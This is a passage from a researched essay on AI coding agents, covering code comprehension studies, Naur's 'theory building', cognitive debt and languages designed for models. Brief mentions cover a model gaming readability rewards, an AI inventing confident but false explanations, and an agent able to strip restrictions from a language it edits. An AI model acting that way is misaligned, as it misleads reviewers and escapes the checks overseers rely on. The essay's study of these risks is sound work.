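Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants who had the assistant and sorted them by how they used it:

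| How participants used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
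| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Participants in the first and fourth rows used code that the assistant had written. Those in the first row also asked about it, took four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. But there were only two of them, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious or capable ones may have chosen to ask. Participants who repeatedly requested fixes had the lowest scores and took the longest.

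In Balepur's study, asking for explanations wasn't associated with better understanding. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for students who pasted in the task description and 74% for those who phrased their requests in terms of specific code elements. Perhaps students asked for an explanation because they were already lost, or perhaps "explain the whole project" is too broad a request to be useful. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to ask questions could show whether asking helps. Explanations can also mislead, as incomplete comments may have done in Kaufman and Murali's experiment on assertions.

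### Diagrams, smaller steps and more legible code

A diagram can show how the parts of a system fit together, which is hard to see when reading one file at a time. Oertel and colleagues cite a 16-person study of Vibe-guide, a tool that displays an agent's project as a graph inside the code editor. The study found that the graph shifted participants' understanding towards the relationships between components. That would help someone decide where to make a change, but not necessarily find a wrong number inside a function. A diagram also doesn't record why someone chose a design. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that helps developers find and state the design decisions behind a task.

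Another option is to work in smaller steps, and seven of Oertel's participants said they request less code at a time. In Balepur's study, students who approved an agent's changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, while those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt scored 62%. The students who approved file by file had also done better on the initial quiz, but the association remained after adjustment for quiz scores.

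The main result of that study is the best evidence for small steps, because the researchers randomly assigned students to the agent or to the chatbot that gave at most five lines at a time. Students who used the chatbot understood the code much better but worked more slowly and less accurately. The small steps may not be the reason, because these students also had to put the pieces together themselves.

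Developers could also train models to write code that people find easier to follow. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested a similar approach on school mathematics. Training a model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. The researchers then trained it to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, and people with limited time also became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as when it was trained only to get correct answers.

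Code would need a different measure of legibility because readers must be able to change a program as well as check it. Balepur and colleagues suggest including readability scores in training but warn that models could learn to exploit them. For example, a model rewarded for short code with few comments might compress a clear ten-line loop into one dense line.

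## What is lost when nobody understands the code

Experiments on comprehension have mostly measured what one person understands about a small program shortly after producing it. But much software stays in use for decades, while its programmers leave and the work it supports changes. The computer scientist Peter Naur had such programs in mind when he argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' main product is their own understanding and that the code is secondary.

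### Naur's argument

Naur called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. The argument has four steps:

1. Programs have to change, because the activities they support change.
2. To change a program well, a programmer must know what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how a new demand resembles what the program already does.
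3. Text can't fully carry this knowledge. It depends on recognizing similarities, and nobody can write down complete criteria for those, any more than for recognizing a face or a tune.
4. A program therefore dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to a request to change it.

Naur's best example is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and access to the first group for advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other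 programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but many unrelated additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. He advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the old program.

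### Does the argument hold for a model?

Programmers still need to know things that the code doesn't record, even though a coding agent can reread a whole codebase on request, which no reader could do in 1985. Suppose a program retries a failed payment at most three times. An agent can find the limit in seconds, but the code may not record that the bank locks the account after a fourth attempt. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) gives similar examples of knowledge that often appears in neither code nor tests, such as which unit a field uses and which approaches the team tried and rejected. Developers who build coding agents report the same problem in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). "Some context simply is not in the code", one of them says. Some teams set their agents to pause until a developer has found someone who knows the missing context.

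Naur's reason for thinking that text can't carry a theory is less convincing now. Software has learned to recognize faces and tunes from examples, without anyone writing down the criteria. A model might likewise learn much of a programmer's knowledge from a large body of text, even if nobody can state that knowledge as rules.

One objection, from a post on the programmer's website ratfactor, is that models only appear to have theories, because people build theories by doing the work while models learn from the text that the work leaves behind. This is truer of a model in training than of a coding agent, which runs the program, sees it fail and revises its guess. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, points out that agents' logs are full of hypotheses about the system and attempts to test them. When he debugs, he usually has agents working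 on the same problem, and they sometimes find the cause first.

Agents are worse at keeping a theory than at building one. As Goedecke notes, they have to start from scratch every session. Some also lose parts of their theory within a session. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) had six leading models explore artificial codebases and periodically describe the architecture. One model's descriptions stayed stable, while a larger model from the same family dropped parts it had already found. Each codebase also contained 15 or 16 hidden design rules, such as a ban on one part using another. According to Gonzo ML's *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, no model reported any of these rules until the prompt defined the types of rule and gave examples. The best model then scored 0.78 out of 1.

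Agents can leave notes for the next session, which again raises the question of how much a text can convey. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) directly disputes Naur and argues that well-written natural language conveys a program's theory very well. In a relevant experiment, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (*The Code of Theseus*, 2026) had models study the structure and project files of 29 Python libraries and write documents about each one's purpose, requirements and architecture. An agent then rebuilt each library from scratch, either with all the documents or with only the statement of purpose. In both cases it also had 30% of the tests and a list of names that the tests needed.

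When the agent had the full documents, the new libraries' division into modules matched the original more closely, scoring 0.63 instead of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. But the agent passed 35.8% of the hidden tests with the documents and 33.7% without them, a difference that could be chance. It evidently learned something from the documents about how the originals were organized, but little about how they behaved. This is only a partial test of Naur's claim, because the original programmers didn't write the documents and most runs used up their allotted steps.

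Goedecke thinks Naur was "dead wrong" that a program dies with its team. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, he describes taking over abandoned codebases by tracing one path through the program from start to finish and slowly branching out. He adds that nobody could rewrite a large system from nothing, because it contains thousands of odd cases that its users depend on. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) replies that someone who takes over a codebase this way builds a new theory rather than recovering the old one. Naur allowed for this, warning that a revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with the code. The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. A newcomer, human or model, can learn how a program works well enough to change it, but the original reasons for how it was written are lost unless someone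 recorded them.

Models have made Naur's advice to start afresh much easier to follow, at least for programs like Carlini's C compiler, where a language standard and large test suites already defined the right behaviour. But if a payroll system's odd rules exist only in its code, discarding the code also discards the specification that a rewrite would need.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work on it. A team that will never work on a program again may therefore have very little cognitive debt, however poorly it understands the code.

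The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey brought the term to wide attention in February 2026 with a story from a course she taught. By the seventh or eighth week, one team of students could no longer make simple changes to their product without breaking something. The team blamed messy code, but when Storey (2026) discussed the problem with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

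Storey distinguishes this from intent debt, which builds up when a system's goals, constraints and reasons go unrecorded or the records go out of date. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, summarizes the distinction by placing technical debt in code, cognitive debt in people and intent debt in artifacts such as documents. A close team that writes nothing down can have a lot of intent debt and hardly any cognitive debt. Storey compares such a team's project to a place with missing road signs, which causes trouble for drivers from out of town. Storey also notes that even perfect documentation wouldn't produce understanding by itself, so a team can have good records and still understand its system poorly.

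Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, calls intent debt the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce. This seems right when nobody recorded the reasons behind the code, since an agent can only guess at them. Agents could keep existing records up to date, but they don't seem to do it unprompted. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave agents projects whose instruction files contained outdated paths. The agents usually found the right place within a few steps, but none corrected the file or suggested correcting it. They had been asked to fix a bug, not to update the file, but most tasks don't include that instruction either. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* points out that outdated notes can be worse than none, because an agent will act on them with full confidence.

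### What practitioners report

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, October 2026) reviews what people in the software industry had written about losing their understanding of code. The researchers kept 76 of 135 candidate sources after checking them for relevance and quality. Of these, 58 were practitioners' articles, 11 came from companies, and most of the rest were preprints. The researchers then grouped individual statements from the sources into themes.

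Several sources report that cognitive debt stays hidden while the code works and the tests pass, then appears when somebody has to change the system or deal with an incident. One source describes a ten-minute fix that became a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and teams where a few people do all the difficult work. Suggested remedies include keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, recording the reasons for decisions, and refusing to merge code that its author can't explain. One source mentions an agent that quizzes developers about generated code and blocks their changes until they can explain it.

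The study doesn't show how common these problems are, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no counts. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were unlikely to find people who ship unread code without trouble. Storey also co-wrote the study, and its sources include her own posts. It is still unknown whether the remedies work.

### Diagnosing a failure outside the specification

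Naur's second example was a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted to the sensors and displays at each site. When something went wrong, the producer's fault-finders relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge of the system, which they had worked on since its design. The programmers who ran individual installations had full documentation and guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

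Suppose one of those sites replaces a temperature sensor with one that reports in Fahrenheit. The program still handles the numbers it receives as its specification requires, so every test passes and any proof remains valid. Somebody has to suspect that the unit has changed. Tests and proofs help by ruling out other causes, but they can't replace the missing knowledge, which is about the factory as much as the code. An agent could probably find the cause quickly if it had the sensor's manual.

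### Changing the system safely

Tests can replace a good deal of understanding when the job is to change a program without breaking it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. Each change began in a fresh session, so the agents had no memory of their earlier work, and hidden tests determined whether they succeeded.

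Agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. If all the earlier features also had to keep working, their success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The losses came almost entirely from code that already failed earlier tests. When an agent's previous code passed those tests and hadn't already solved the next task, the agent did about as well as it did with the developers' code (57.0% against 54.3%).

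One task was to make a library for reading schedules work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer fixed the problem once for the whole module. The agent fixed it only in the code that the task would run, and later failed a task that it could complete on the developer's version. The agent's fix is much like the patches that Naur complained about.

So an agent with no lasting theory can apparently maintain a program if its earlier changes really worked. But the projects were small, with a median of about 1,700 lines, and three changes are too few to show the kind of decay that Naur described over ten years. A proof would protect earlier behaviour more firmly than tests, but only the behaviour in its specification. If customers rely on an odd case that nobody specified, the next rewrite can remove it without affecting the proof.

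### Noticing what nobody wanted

The developer who blogs as softwaredoug (2026) casually mentioned using the browser's local storage, which keeps data on the user's device. The rest of the application used a central database. Agents preserved this exception by adding layers of code that probably tripled the program's length. The developer discovered this by reading the code, then deleted much of it and arrived at a better design.

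Tests probably wouldn't catch this, because the program did what the developer literally asked for. A proof could establish that the program stores user data only in the database, but somebody would have to think of that requirement first. Someone reading the code can come across something they would never have thought to forbid. But readers also overlook things in long programs, and Thompson's compiler attack left nothing in the source code for them to find.

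### Finding out what the specification should have said

A program might remove duplicates from a mailing list by comparing the text of the addresses. A developer who reads the code may wonder whether Ann@example.com and ann@example.com should count as the same address. If nobody raises the question, the tests may not include such a pair, and a proof that the program compares addresses character by character will still succeed.

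People can find such gaps without reading the code. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a method in which the program's failures on particular cases prompt the repairs. A person, not the agent, approves the general rule that explains a failure, and the agent changes the program to follow it. For the mailing list, the person would have to decide whether the two addresses belong to one subscriber, and reading the code would not settle that.

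A failed proof can also expose a missing condition, as it did for the one *Verina* task that turned out to be false as stated. People can therefore find missing conditions without understanding much of the code, but they still need to understand what the program is for. Learning from failures also requires some failures to happen first, which is acceptable when a subscriber gets a second copy of a newsletter but not when a patient gets the wrong dose of a drug.

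### Answering for harm

Willison called StrongDM's ban on reading code "wildly irresponsible" for a company that makes security software, though he thought the experiment deserved close attention. If such software let an intruder into a hospital's records, the hospital would want to know how it happened, whether the company could have prevented it, and whether it could happen again.

The company could be held accountable whether or not anyone had read the code, but it might not be able to answer those questions. One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says programmers normally trust an author to understand their own code, but can no longer safely assume this. A model could explain the code afterwards, but another source warns that it may "invent a confident-sounding reason". Test records and proofs would be better evidence. A company that has proved that only authorized users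 can open a record has arguably taken more care than one whose engineers skimmed the code. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and to do that responsibly they need to know what the proof doesn't cover.

### Most people can't read the software they use

Hardly anyone who uses a banking app could read its code, and programmers depend on operating systems and libraries whose code they have never read. Goedecke points out that every programmer's understanding stops at some level. He considers understanding one value among many, which a company may sensibly trade for speed or legal compliance. Nobody wants to ban new colleagues or outside libraries, though both also make a codebase harder to understand.

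But people can usually get by without understanding Linux because other people understand it. Tavantzis and colleagues apply the same idea to teams, where a gap in one person's knowledge becomes a problem only if no colleague can fill it. When an agent has written a program that nobody has read, there may be no colleague who can. Goedecke's experience suggests that companies can survive this, since large ones already have plenty of code whose authors have left.

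A model could also fill in for the missing colleague, since it can explain or repair the code at any hour. How well this works depends on how well the person asking understands the system. Goedecke runs several agents at once and rejects about 80% of their responses after a quick look, because they don't fit his understanding of the system. Only about 10% of their output ends up in the changes he submits. He was writing when GPT-5.4 was current, and newer agents probably do better, but someone without that understanding would have had no basis for rejecting any of the responses. Willison lost his understanding of his own projects by having agents build whole features that he didn't review. In a passage that Storey quotes in a talk, he describes "getting lost in my own projects".

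### When reading adds little

Some programs are so easy to check that reading them may not be worth the time. Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, describes ShellSyntaxTree, which analyzes the structure of commands for the bash and PowerShell command lines. An AI assistant called Netclaw uses it to decide whether a command matches one that the user has already approved, so a mistake could let an unapproved command run. Stannard nevertheless reviews almost none of the code, and he has left an agent working on it for two and a half days. He gives three reasons why this works:

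- **The task is narrow.** The program reports how a command is structured and doesn't judge whether it is safe. If a command is too complex to analyze, the program reports that instead of guessing.
- **Checking is cheap.** Thousands of sample commands run in under a minute, and each change to the program has to pass all of them.
- **Feedback is fast.** Stannard also develops Netclaw, so he can find new mistakes within a day or two, and he adds each one to the test suite.

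Stannard uses the time he saves to work on the specification and collect examples from Netclaw's logs. He says that most projects lack these properties and that people should read most of the code that models write.

Even Stannard's own project has a weakness, because its samples may not include the kind of command an attacker would write. The bash samples come from commands that AI assistants issued in ordinary use, and the PowerShell samples adapt the same uses. An attacker would try to write a harmful command that the parser mistakes for a harmless `git pull`. Reading the code might not reveal a flaw that allows this, especially to someone who, like Stannard, doesn't know the full syntax of either language. Fuzzing the parser, or comparing its results with those of bash's own parser, would probably be a better use of his time than reading the code.

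### Does code quality matter if only models read the code?

Mark Seemann raised this question on the ploeh blog in July 2026. He defines code quality as how well code is structured and how easy it is to read and change, and he traces most of the usual advice about it to the limits of human minds. For example, programmers avoid duplicated code because someone who changes one copy easily overlooks the others. If a model could reliably find and change every copy, duplication might do no harm.

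Seemann suspects that models have limits too, so their code could still become steadily harder for them to work with, and the resulting problems might be too unlike human ones for people to troubleshoot. He calls this mostly idle speculation, but Pan and colleagues provide a little evidence. When an agent's earlier code passed its tests, neither the size of the change nor how far its choice of files differed from the developers' predicted trouble with the next task. But when that code was simpler, the agent succeeded more often at tasks it had failed when starting from the developers' version. Pan and colleagues examined 24 associations, so this one could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that models handle complicated code as well as simple code. People will also need code they can read as long as they have to step in when models get stuck.

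### Giving up readable code altogether

Some people would drop human-readable code entirely. They compare programming to chess and Go, where programs first imitated human players, then trained against themselves and found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. If code develops the same way, they argue, people will study programs from outside, as physicists study nature, and other AI tools will check that the programs are correct and safe. Comments and tidy structure would then be wasted effort, because the model that wrote a program could always change it.

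Software differs from chess and physics in important ways that weaken the analogy. A chess program trains against an exact rule for who has won, but most software has no complete rule for what counts as right. Physicists also don't have to guard against deliberate deception, whereas a program can behave normally in every test and differently when someone types a secret password. And people may not always be able to go back to the model for help, since companies retire models and change their prices. Others object that at least some people must be able to check what AI systems build and intervene when it goes wrong, even if models become far better programmers than people.

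People could also accept that nobody will understand much of the code and prove things about it instead. In a TIME essay, *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) called for mathematical verification to become a national mission. Proof is a good substitute for reading where mistakes are serious and experts agree on what the code must do, as with encryption. But good specifications are now scarcer than proofs, so a national mission would probably achieve more by paying people to write and review specifications for the software everyone depends on. It would also have to keep some of them on afterwards, because changes in the world can make a specification wrong without invalidating the proof.

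## Programming languages designed for, or by, AI systems

Python has features that exist mainly for human readers, such as English keywords and a colon before each indented block. If models write most code and people read less of it, a language could drop some of these features and add others. There are three different proposals for doing this:

- **People design a language for models to write.** Jordan Hubbard, who co-founded the FreeBSD operating system, released NanoLang in January 2026. Chris Tate of the web company Vercel introduced Zero in May.
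- **Models design the language.** AILANG comes closest, since models did much of the design and wrote all of its code.
- **Models write machine code directly,** with no programming language in between. Elon Musk has predicted this.

### Who does the designing?

In *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans*, Edmondson (2026) describes his role in AILANG as that of a product manager who decides which features to work on. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all review each design document, so that the language doesn't suit only one of them. Edmondson was surprised to discover that AILANG had no loops because the models had asked to leave them out.

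But what a model proposes may depend a good deal on the conversation. In Reitz (2025), *The Language an LLM Would Invent*, Claude outlines a language in which a program is a plain description, such as "Take this API response and add a timestamp". Tools for handling dates would be available without being imported, whereas a file in AILANG can use only the outside functions that it names. Claude's language is only a thought experiment, and it would bring back the problem with "remove duplicates", since a description can have two readings.

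Edmondson also noticed that ideas from his chats with AI about cosmology had entered AILANG's founding principles through the assistant's memory of past conversations. He suggests that AI may be teaching people the language it wants, partly because other AI languages have independently arrived at some of the same features. These similarities could also arise because the models and their users have learned from much the same programming advice. Ronacher (2026), in *A Language For Agents*, warns that agents' statements about what they want are unreliable. He suggests counting how many edits and attempts they need for common tasks.

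A LessWrong post, *your software should build itself*, proposes letting an agent edit the language it programs in. Such an agent could also remove any restriction the language placed on it, so somebody would have to enforce the important restrictions outside the language.

### Fewer tokens

Every token that a model reads or writes takes computing power. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimPy, the first Python grammar designed to reduce this computation. A Python function begins with `def`, a name, parameters in parentheses and a colon. SimPy replaces `def` with a single new token and drops the parentheses and colon, because a machine can tell where the parameters end without them. Another token replaces the line break and indent that start a block. SimPy keeps all the names, and a program has the same logical structure in both notations, so a converter can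 translate it either way by fixed rules.

ilo, which Daniel John Morris released as an open-source language in February 2026, shortens programs much further. This function multiplies a price by a quantity:

```
tot p:n q:n>n;*p q
```

The function `tot` takes two numbers, p and q, and returns a number. The operator comes first, so `*p q` means p × q. The ilo documentation compares a slightly longer function, which also adds tax, with four lines of Python. It lists 10 tokens and 20 characters for ilo, and 30 tokens and 90 characters for Python, which would be a 67% saving in tokens. But the ilo line has 36 characters, and GPT-4's tokenizer rules would split it into at least 19 tokens, compared with about 27 for the Python. That would reduce the saving to roughly 30%.

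NERD, a language from about the same time, replaces symbols with short English words, so a sum is written `a plus b`. Using `plus` instead of `+` doesn't save tokens, because a plus sign takes one token and a common word usually does too.

Saving tokens in these ways makes code harder for people to read. A converter can restore the layout that SimPy removes, but it can't recover the names `price` and `quantity` from ilo's `p` and `q`.

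### One way to write each thing, and explicit types

A Python programmer can count how often a value occurs in a list with a built-in function, a loop or a one-line expression. The designers of AILANG, ilo and Zero all prefer to offer one way of doing each thing, which leaves a model fewer choices to get wrong. AILANG programs go through a list by recursion, in which a function calls itself. In AILANG's notation, counting could look like this:

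```
pure func count(xs: List[int], v: int) -> int {
  match xs {
    [] => 0,
    ::(x, rest) =>
      if x == v then 1 + count(rest, v)
      else count(rest, v)
  }
}
```

A recursive function that counts how often a value appears in a list returns zero if the list is empty. Otherwise, it processes the first element, x, and calls itself on the rest. Edmondson argues that this style suits models because every case is visible at once and there is no running total to track. The compiler can also report a missing case. He adds that a model needn't consider whether the code stops, but this goes too far, since a recursive function can run forever, just as a loop can.

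A single style helps human readers too, because they have fewer variants to learn. Banning loops probably doesn't help most of them, since most learned to program with loops.

Explicit types are easier to defend. A type says what kind of value something is, as in this first line for `drop_repeated`:

```python
def drop_repeated(values: list[int]) -> list[int]:
```

If a function is declared to take a list of integers, a type checker can reject, before the program runs, a call that passes a list of names. Many modern languages let programmers omit types and have the compiler work them out. Ronacher points out that agents often read a file without running the tool that would show them the missing types. People who review a proposed change on a website have the same problem. Willison used to avoid writing types because they slowed him down, but he finds them much more attractive now that an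 agent writes the code.

### Declared effects

A function can do more than return a result. It might print text, change a file or send data over the network, and programmers call these actions effects. In AILANG, the first line of a function has to list them:

```
export func clean_list(path: string) -> string ! {IO @limit=3, FS}
```

This function may print to the screen up to three times (`IO @limit=3`) and may read and write files (`FS`). The list doesn't include `Net`, so the compiler rejects the function if it uses the network. Whoever runs the program must also grant these effects, with a command such as `ailang run --caps IO,FS clean_list.ail`.

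Edmondson says that such limits prevent an agent from deleting a production database, because a function without the database effect can't reach one. They do prevent some deletions, but SQLite keeps a whole database in an ordinary file, so a function with permission to write to any file could still destroy it. A more useful permission would name the files or folders that the function may change.

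Zero has a similar rule. According to InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026), a function can reach the outside world only if its caller passes it a value called `World`, and the compiler enforces this.

Declaring effects makes a function's first line longer, but it lets a reviewer see what effects the function may have without reading the rest. If a function for cleaning up a mailing list declares network access, the reviewer can ask why.

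### Mandatory tests

NanoLang's compiler refuses to compile a function that doesn't come with a test, which the language calls a shadow block:

```
fn double(x: int) -> int {
    return (* x 2)
}

shadow double {
    assert (== (double 4) 8)
}
```

If the compiler requires a test for every function, readers get a worked example next to each one, and an agent can't postpone the tests until it has run out of time. But the compiler can check only that a test exists, not whether it is any good. For example, the test `assert (== 1 1)` doesn't check anything the function does.

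NanoLang comes with 6,170 lines of machine-checked proof about the core of the language. Neward notes that the proofs don't cover effects, calls to code in other languages, or the translation into executable code. The proofs are about the language itself, so they also don't show that any particular program written in it is correct.

### Error messages for agents

Compilers usually describe errors in sentences, whose wording can change from one version to the next. Zero can also report errors as structured data. In simplified form, the report for a misspelled name might look like this:

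```json
{"code": "NAM003", "name": "cuont", "repair": "declare-missing-symbol"}
```

The code stays the same between versions, so an agent or a script can rely on it. The agent can also ask for a repair plan, which it can accept, edit or reject. Being able to reject the plan matters because in this example it suggests declaring `cuont`, when the programmer obviously meant `count`.

Hacker News commenters objected that compilers have had error messages like these for decades. Structured reports don't make anything worse for people, since a compiler can also print an ordinary sentence.

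AILANG's error messages can include a counterexample. Edmondson shows a function that subtracts a discount from a price, with the postcondition that the result is never negative. The solver Z3 finds that a price of 0 and a discount of 1 give −1, a counterexample as useful to a person as to a model. His other example, a tax function, passes the check, but its postcondition is so weak that a function that always returned zero tax would pass too.

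### How much does shorter code save?

Sun and colleagues converted a large collection of Python programs to SimPy and counted tokens with the tokenizers of 14 models. SimPy reduced token counts by 8.6% to 34.7%. The reductions were largest for CodeBERT and GPT-2, whose old tokenizers handle code badly, while the reduction with GPT-4's tokenizer was 10.4%. Better tokenizers reduced token counts more than the new grammar did. The original Python programs took 1.33 billion tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 0.71 billion with GPT-4's, a 47% reduction with no loss of readability.

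To find out whether SimPy reduces accuracy, Sun and colleagues trained three small models and gave them ten tries at each problem in HumanEval:

| Share of problems solved | Trained on Python | Trained on SimPy | Trained on Python, then SimPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7.32% | 5.49% | 9.15% |
| TinyLlama | 13.41% | 9.76% | 14.02% |
| Pythia | 9.76% | 9.15% | 10.00% |

Models that learned only SimPy did worse than those that learned only Python. Models that learned Python and then SimPy did slightly better than the Python-only models, but they also had a second round of training on the same programs. CodeGen's gain was only three problems. When TinyLlama's second round used only a tenth of the SimPy data, its score fell to 3.66%, lower than with no SimPy training. These models are tiny by current standards, and the results show mainly that a model can learn a grammar like SimPy's if it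 gets enough examples.

An agent also spends tokens on reasoning, running tests and fixing mistakes. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, July 2026) compared this token use across four ordinary languages, Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Five models attempted 100 programming-contest problems in each language, for 2,000 runs in total. The agents could see all the tests and run them any number of times.

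Success rates varied little between languages, except that the small model Gemma solved 62% of the problems in OCaml and 82–86% in the other languages. Token use varied more. Depending on the model, the same problem took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens in OCaml as in Python. OCaml is a concise language that appears much less often than Python in public collections of code.

For the three open-weight models, the median run produced 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,972 in Java, although the median programs were about the same length, at 272 and 276 tokens. Much of the extra output came from repairing errors. Of Gemma's failed OCaml attempts, 92% didn't compile. On one problem, Gemma had the right algorithm from the start but made no progress, sometimes resubmitting identical code, until it found the error in its OCaml.

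In Python, the finished program made up only about 6% of a typical run's output. A new language that cut the program's length by two-thirds would save about 4% of the output, plus some more from shorter drafts. The saving would be a larger share of the output for a model that makes few mistakes. GPT-5.5 typically produced only 643 tokens per Python problem, and a 190-token program, the median for the other models, would be nearly a third of that.

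GPT-5.5's results also suggest that token use depends on more than the model's familiarity with a language. It used 30% more tokens in Java than in Python, the same increase as in OCaml, although a large public collection of code contains about as much Java as Python. The study tested no language designed for AI, and its contest problems are much smaller than ordinary software. Still, compile errors probably matter more than parentheses to a designer who wants to reduce token use.

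### The designers' own benchmarks

Edmondson reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially scored 66.7 percentage points lower in AILANG than in Python on his benchmark, but eventually scored 4.5 points higher. This is impressive for a language that the model had learned only from its prompt. But Edmondson used the gaps that the benchmark exposed to decide what to change in AILANG, so he could have tailored the language to those problems. Success on new problems would be better evidence. Weaker models could solve the same problems in Python but often couldn't write working AILANG.

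The maker of Vera, another language for models, published less flattering results. On VeraBench, a set of 50 problems, five of six models did worse in Vera than in Python:

| Programs that gave the right results | Vera | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 96% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 93% |

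All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may perform better in an unfamiliar language. With so few problems, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

### Can a prompt make up for missing training data?

A new language starts at a disadvantage because models were trained on little or no code in it. *How a New DSL May Survive in the Era of LLMs* (Cotton, 2026) describes how this disadvantage can perpetuate itself. Models write established languages well, so people use them to produce more code in those languages, and future models then train on that code. Established languages also have better type checkers and other tools, which catch a model's mistakes immediately.

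Putting a language's manual in the prompt may not be enough for a model to write working code in that language. Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a file that Hubbard had written to teach models NanoLang and asked for a program that draws a fractal. The result didn't compile. Willison then gave it to Claude Code, along with the compiler and the project's example programs. The agent searched the examples, read the compiler's errors and produced a working program.

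Cotton had more success with a single instruction file for his own language, Web Pipe, but Web Pipe incorporates languages that models already know, such as JavaScript and SQL. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) found that leading models could learn SPELL, an unusual new language, from their prompts and complete difficult tasks with it.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that consults a programming language's manual as it works. It can view the table of contents, open a section or search by meaning. Searching by meaning helps because an agent that doesn't know a language may not know its terminology. The agent then tests its understanding by running code.

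Sharma and Thorat (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on four deliberately strange languages. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote programs to generate the required code instead of writing it directly. Weaker agents improved little when given extra attempts or written advice based on this strategy.

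Wu and colleagues saw a milder form of the same behaviour. GPT-5.5 tried out ideas in Python on 27% of the OCaml problems. On one OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored in Python for 23 turns, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. If agents work out their solutions in Python, a new language can't save them many tokens.

So a manual alone may not be enough for a model to use the language, but a strong agent that also has a compiler and examples can use it. If the manual takes 5,000 tokens and each program is 100 tokens shorter, an agent has to write 50 programs before it saves any tokens. It would save money sooner, because reading a token costs less than writing one. Future models would need less instruction if they saw the language in training.

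How well agents program in a language depends on its documentation and build tools as well as on training data. Ronacher finds that agents can program in Zig, which is relatively rare and changes quickly, if he points them to the right documentation. They do worse than he would expect in Apple's Swift, which is well represented in their training data, because its build tools are awkward.

A new language also lacks libraries, but agents have made this less of a problem. Ronacher had an agent rewrite an Ethernet driver in JavaScript because that was easier than connecting his program to an existing version in another language. Valim (2026) writes in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era* that agents make it easier for a small community to build its libraries, but that people may stop collaborating on shared libraries if each person can have an agent write a private one. Fewer people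 would then look for bugs in any one version.

### Skipping source code

The blogger es617 discusses Musk's prediction that AI will turn a person's request directly into optimized machine instructions. This would avoid the need to learn a new language, but machine code has most of the same disadvantages, and they are worse. The loop in `maximum` takes eight RISC-V instructions, which refer to registers and memory addresses instead of names. A program for a phone's ARM processor also won't run on an x86 laptop, so the model would have to write the program again or translate it, whereas a compiler already produces code for each processor by fixed rules.

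es617 agrees with engineers who think the idea is crazy today but takes it seriously for the future. When a company ships source code that nobody has reviewed, people can still read it after something goes wrong. Without source code, the usual tools for comparing versions, reviewing changes and finding bugs no longer apply. es617 goes too far in saying that nothing would be left to audit, because specialists can analyze machine code and agents can now prove theorems about it. But this is much harder than reading Python.

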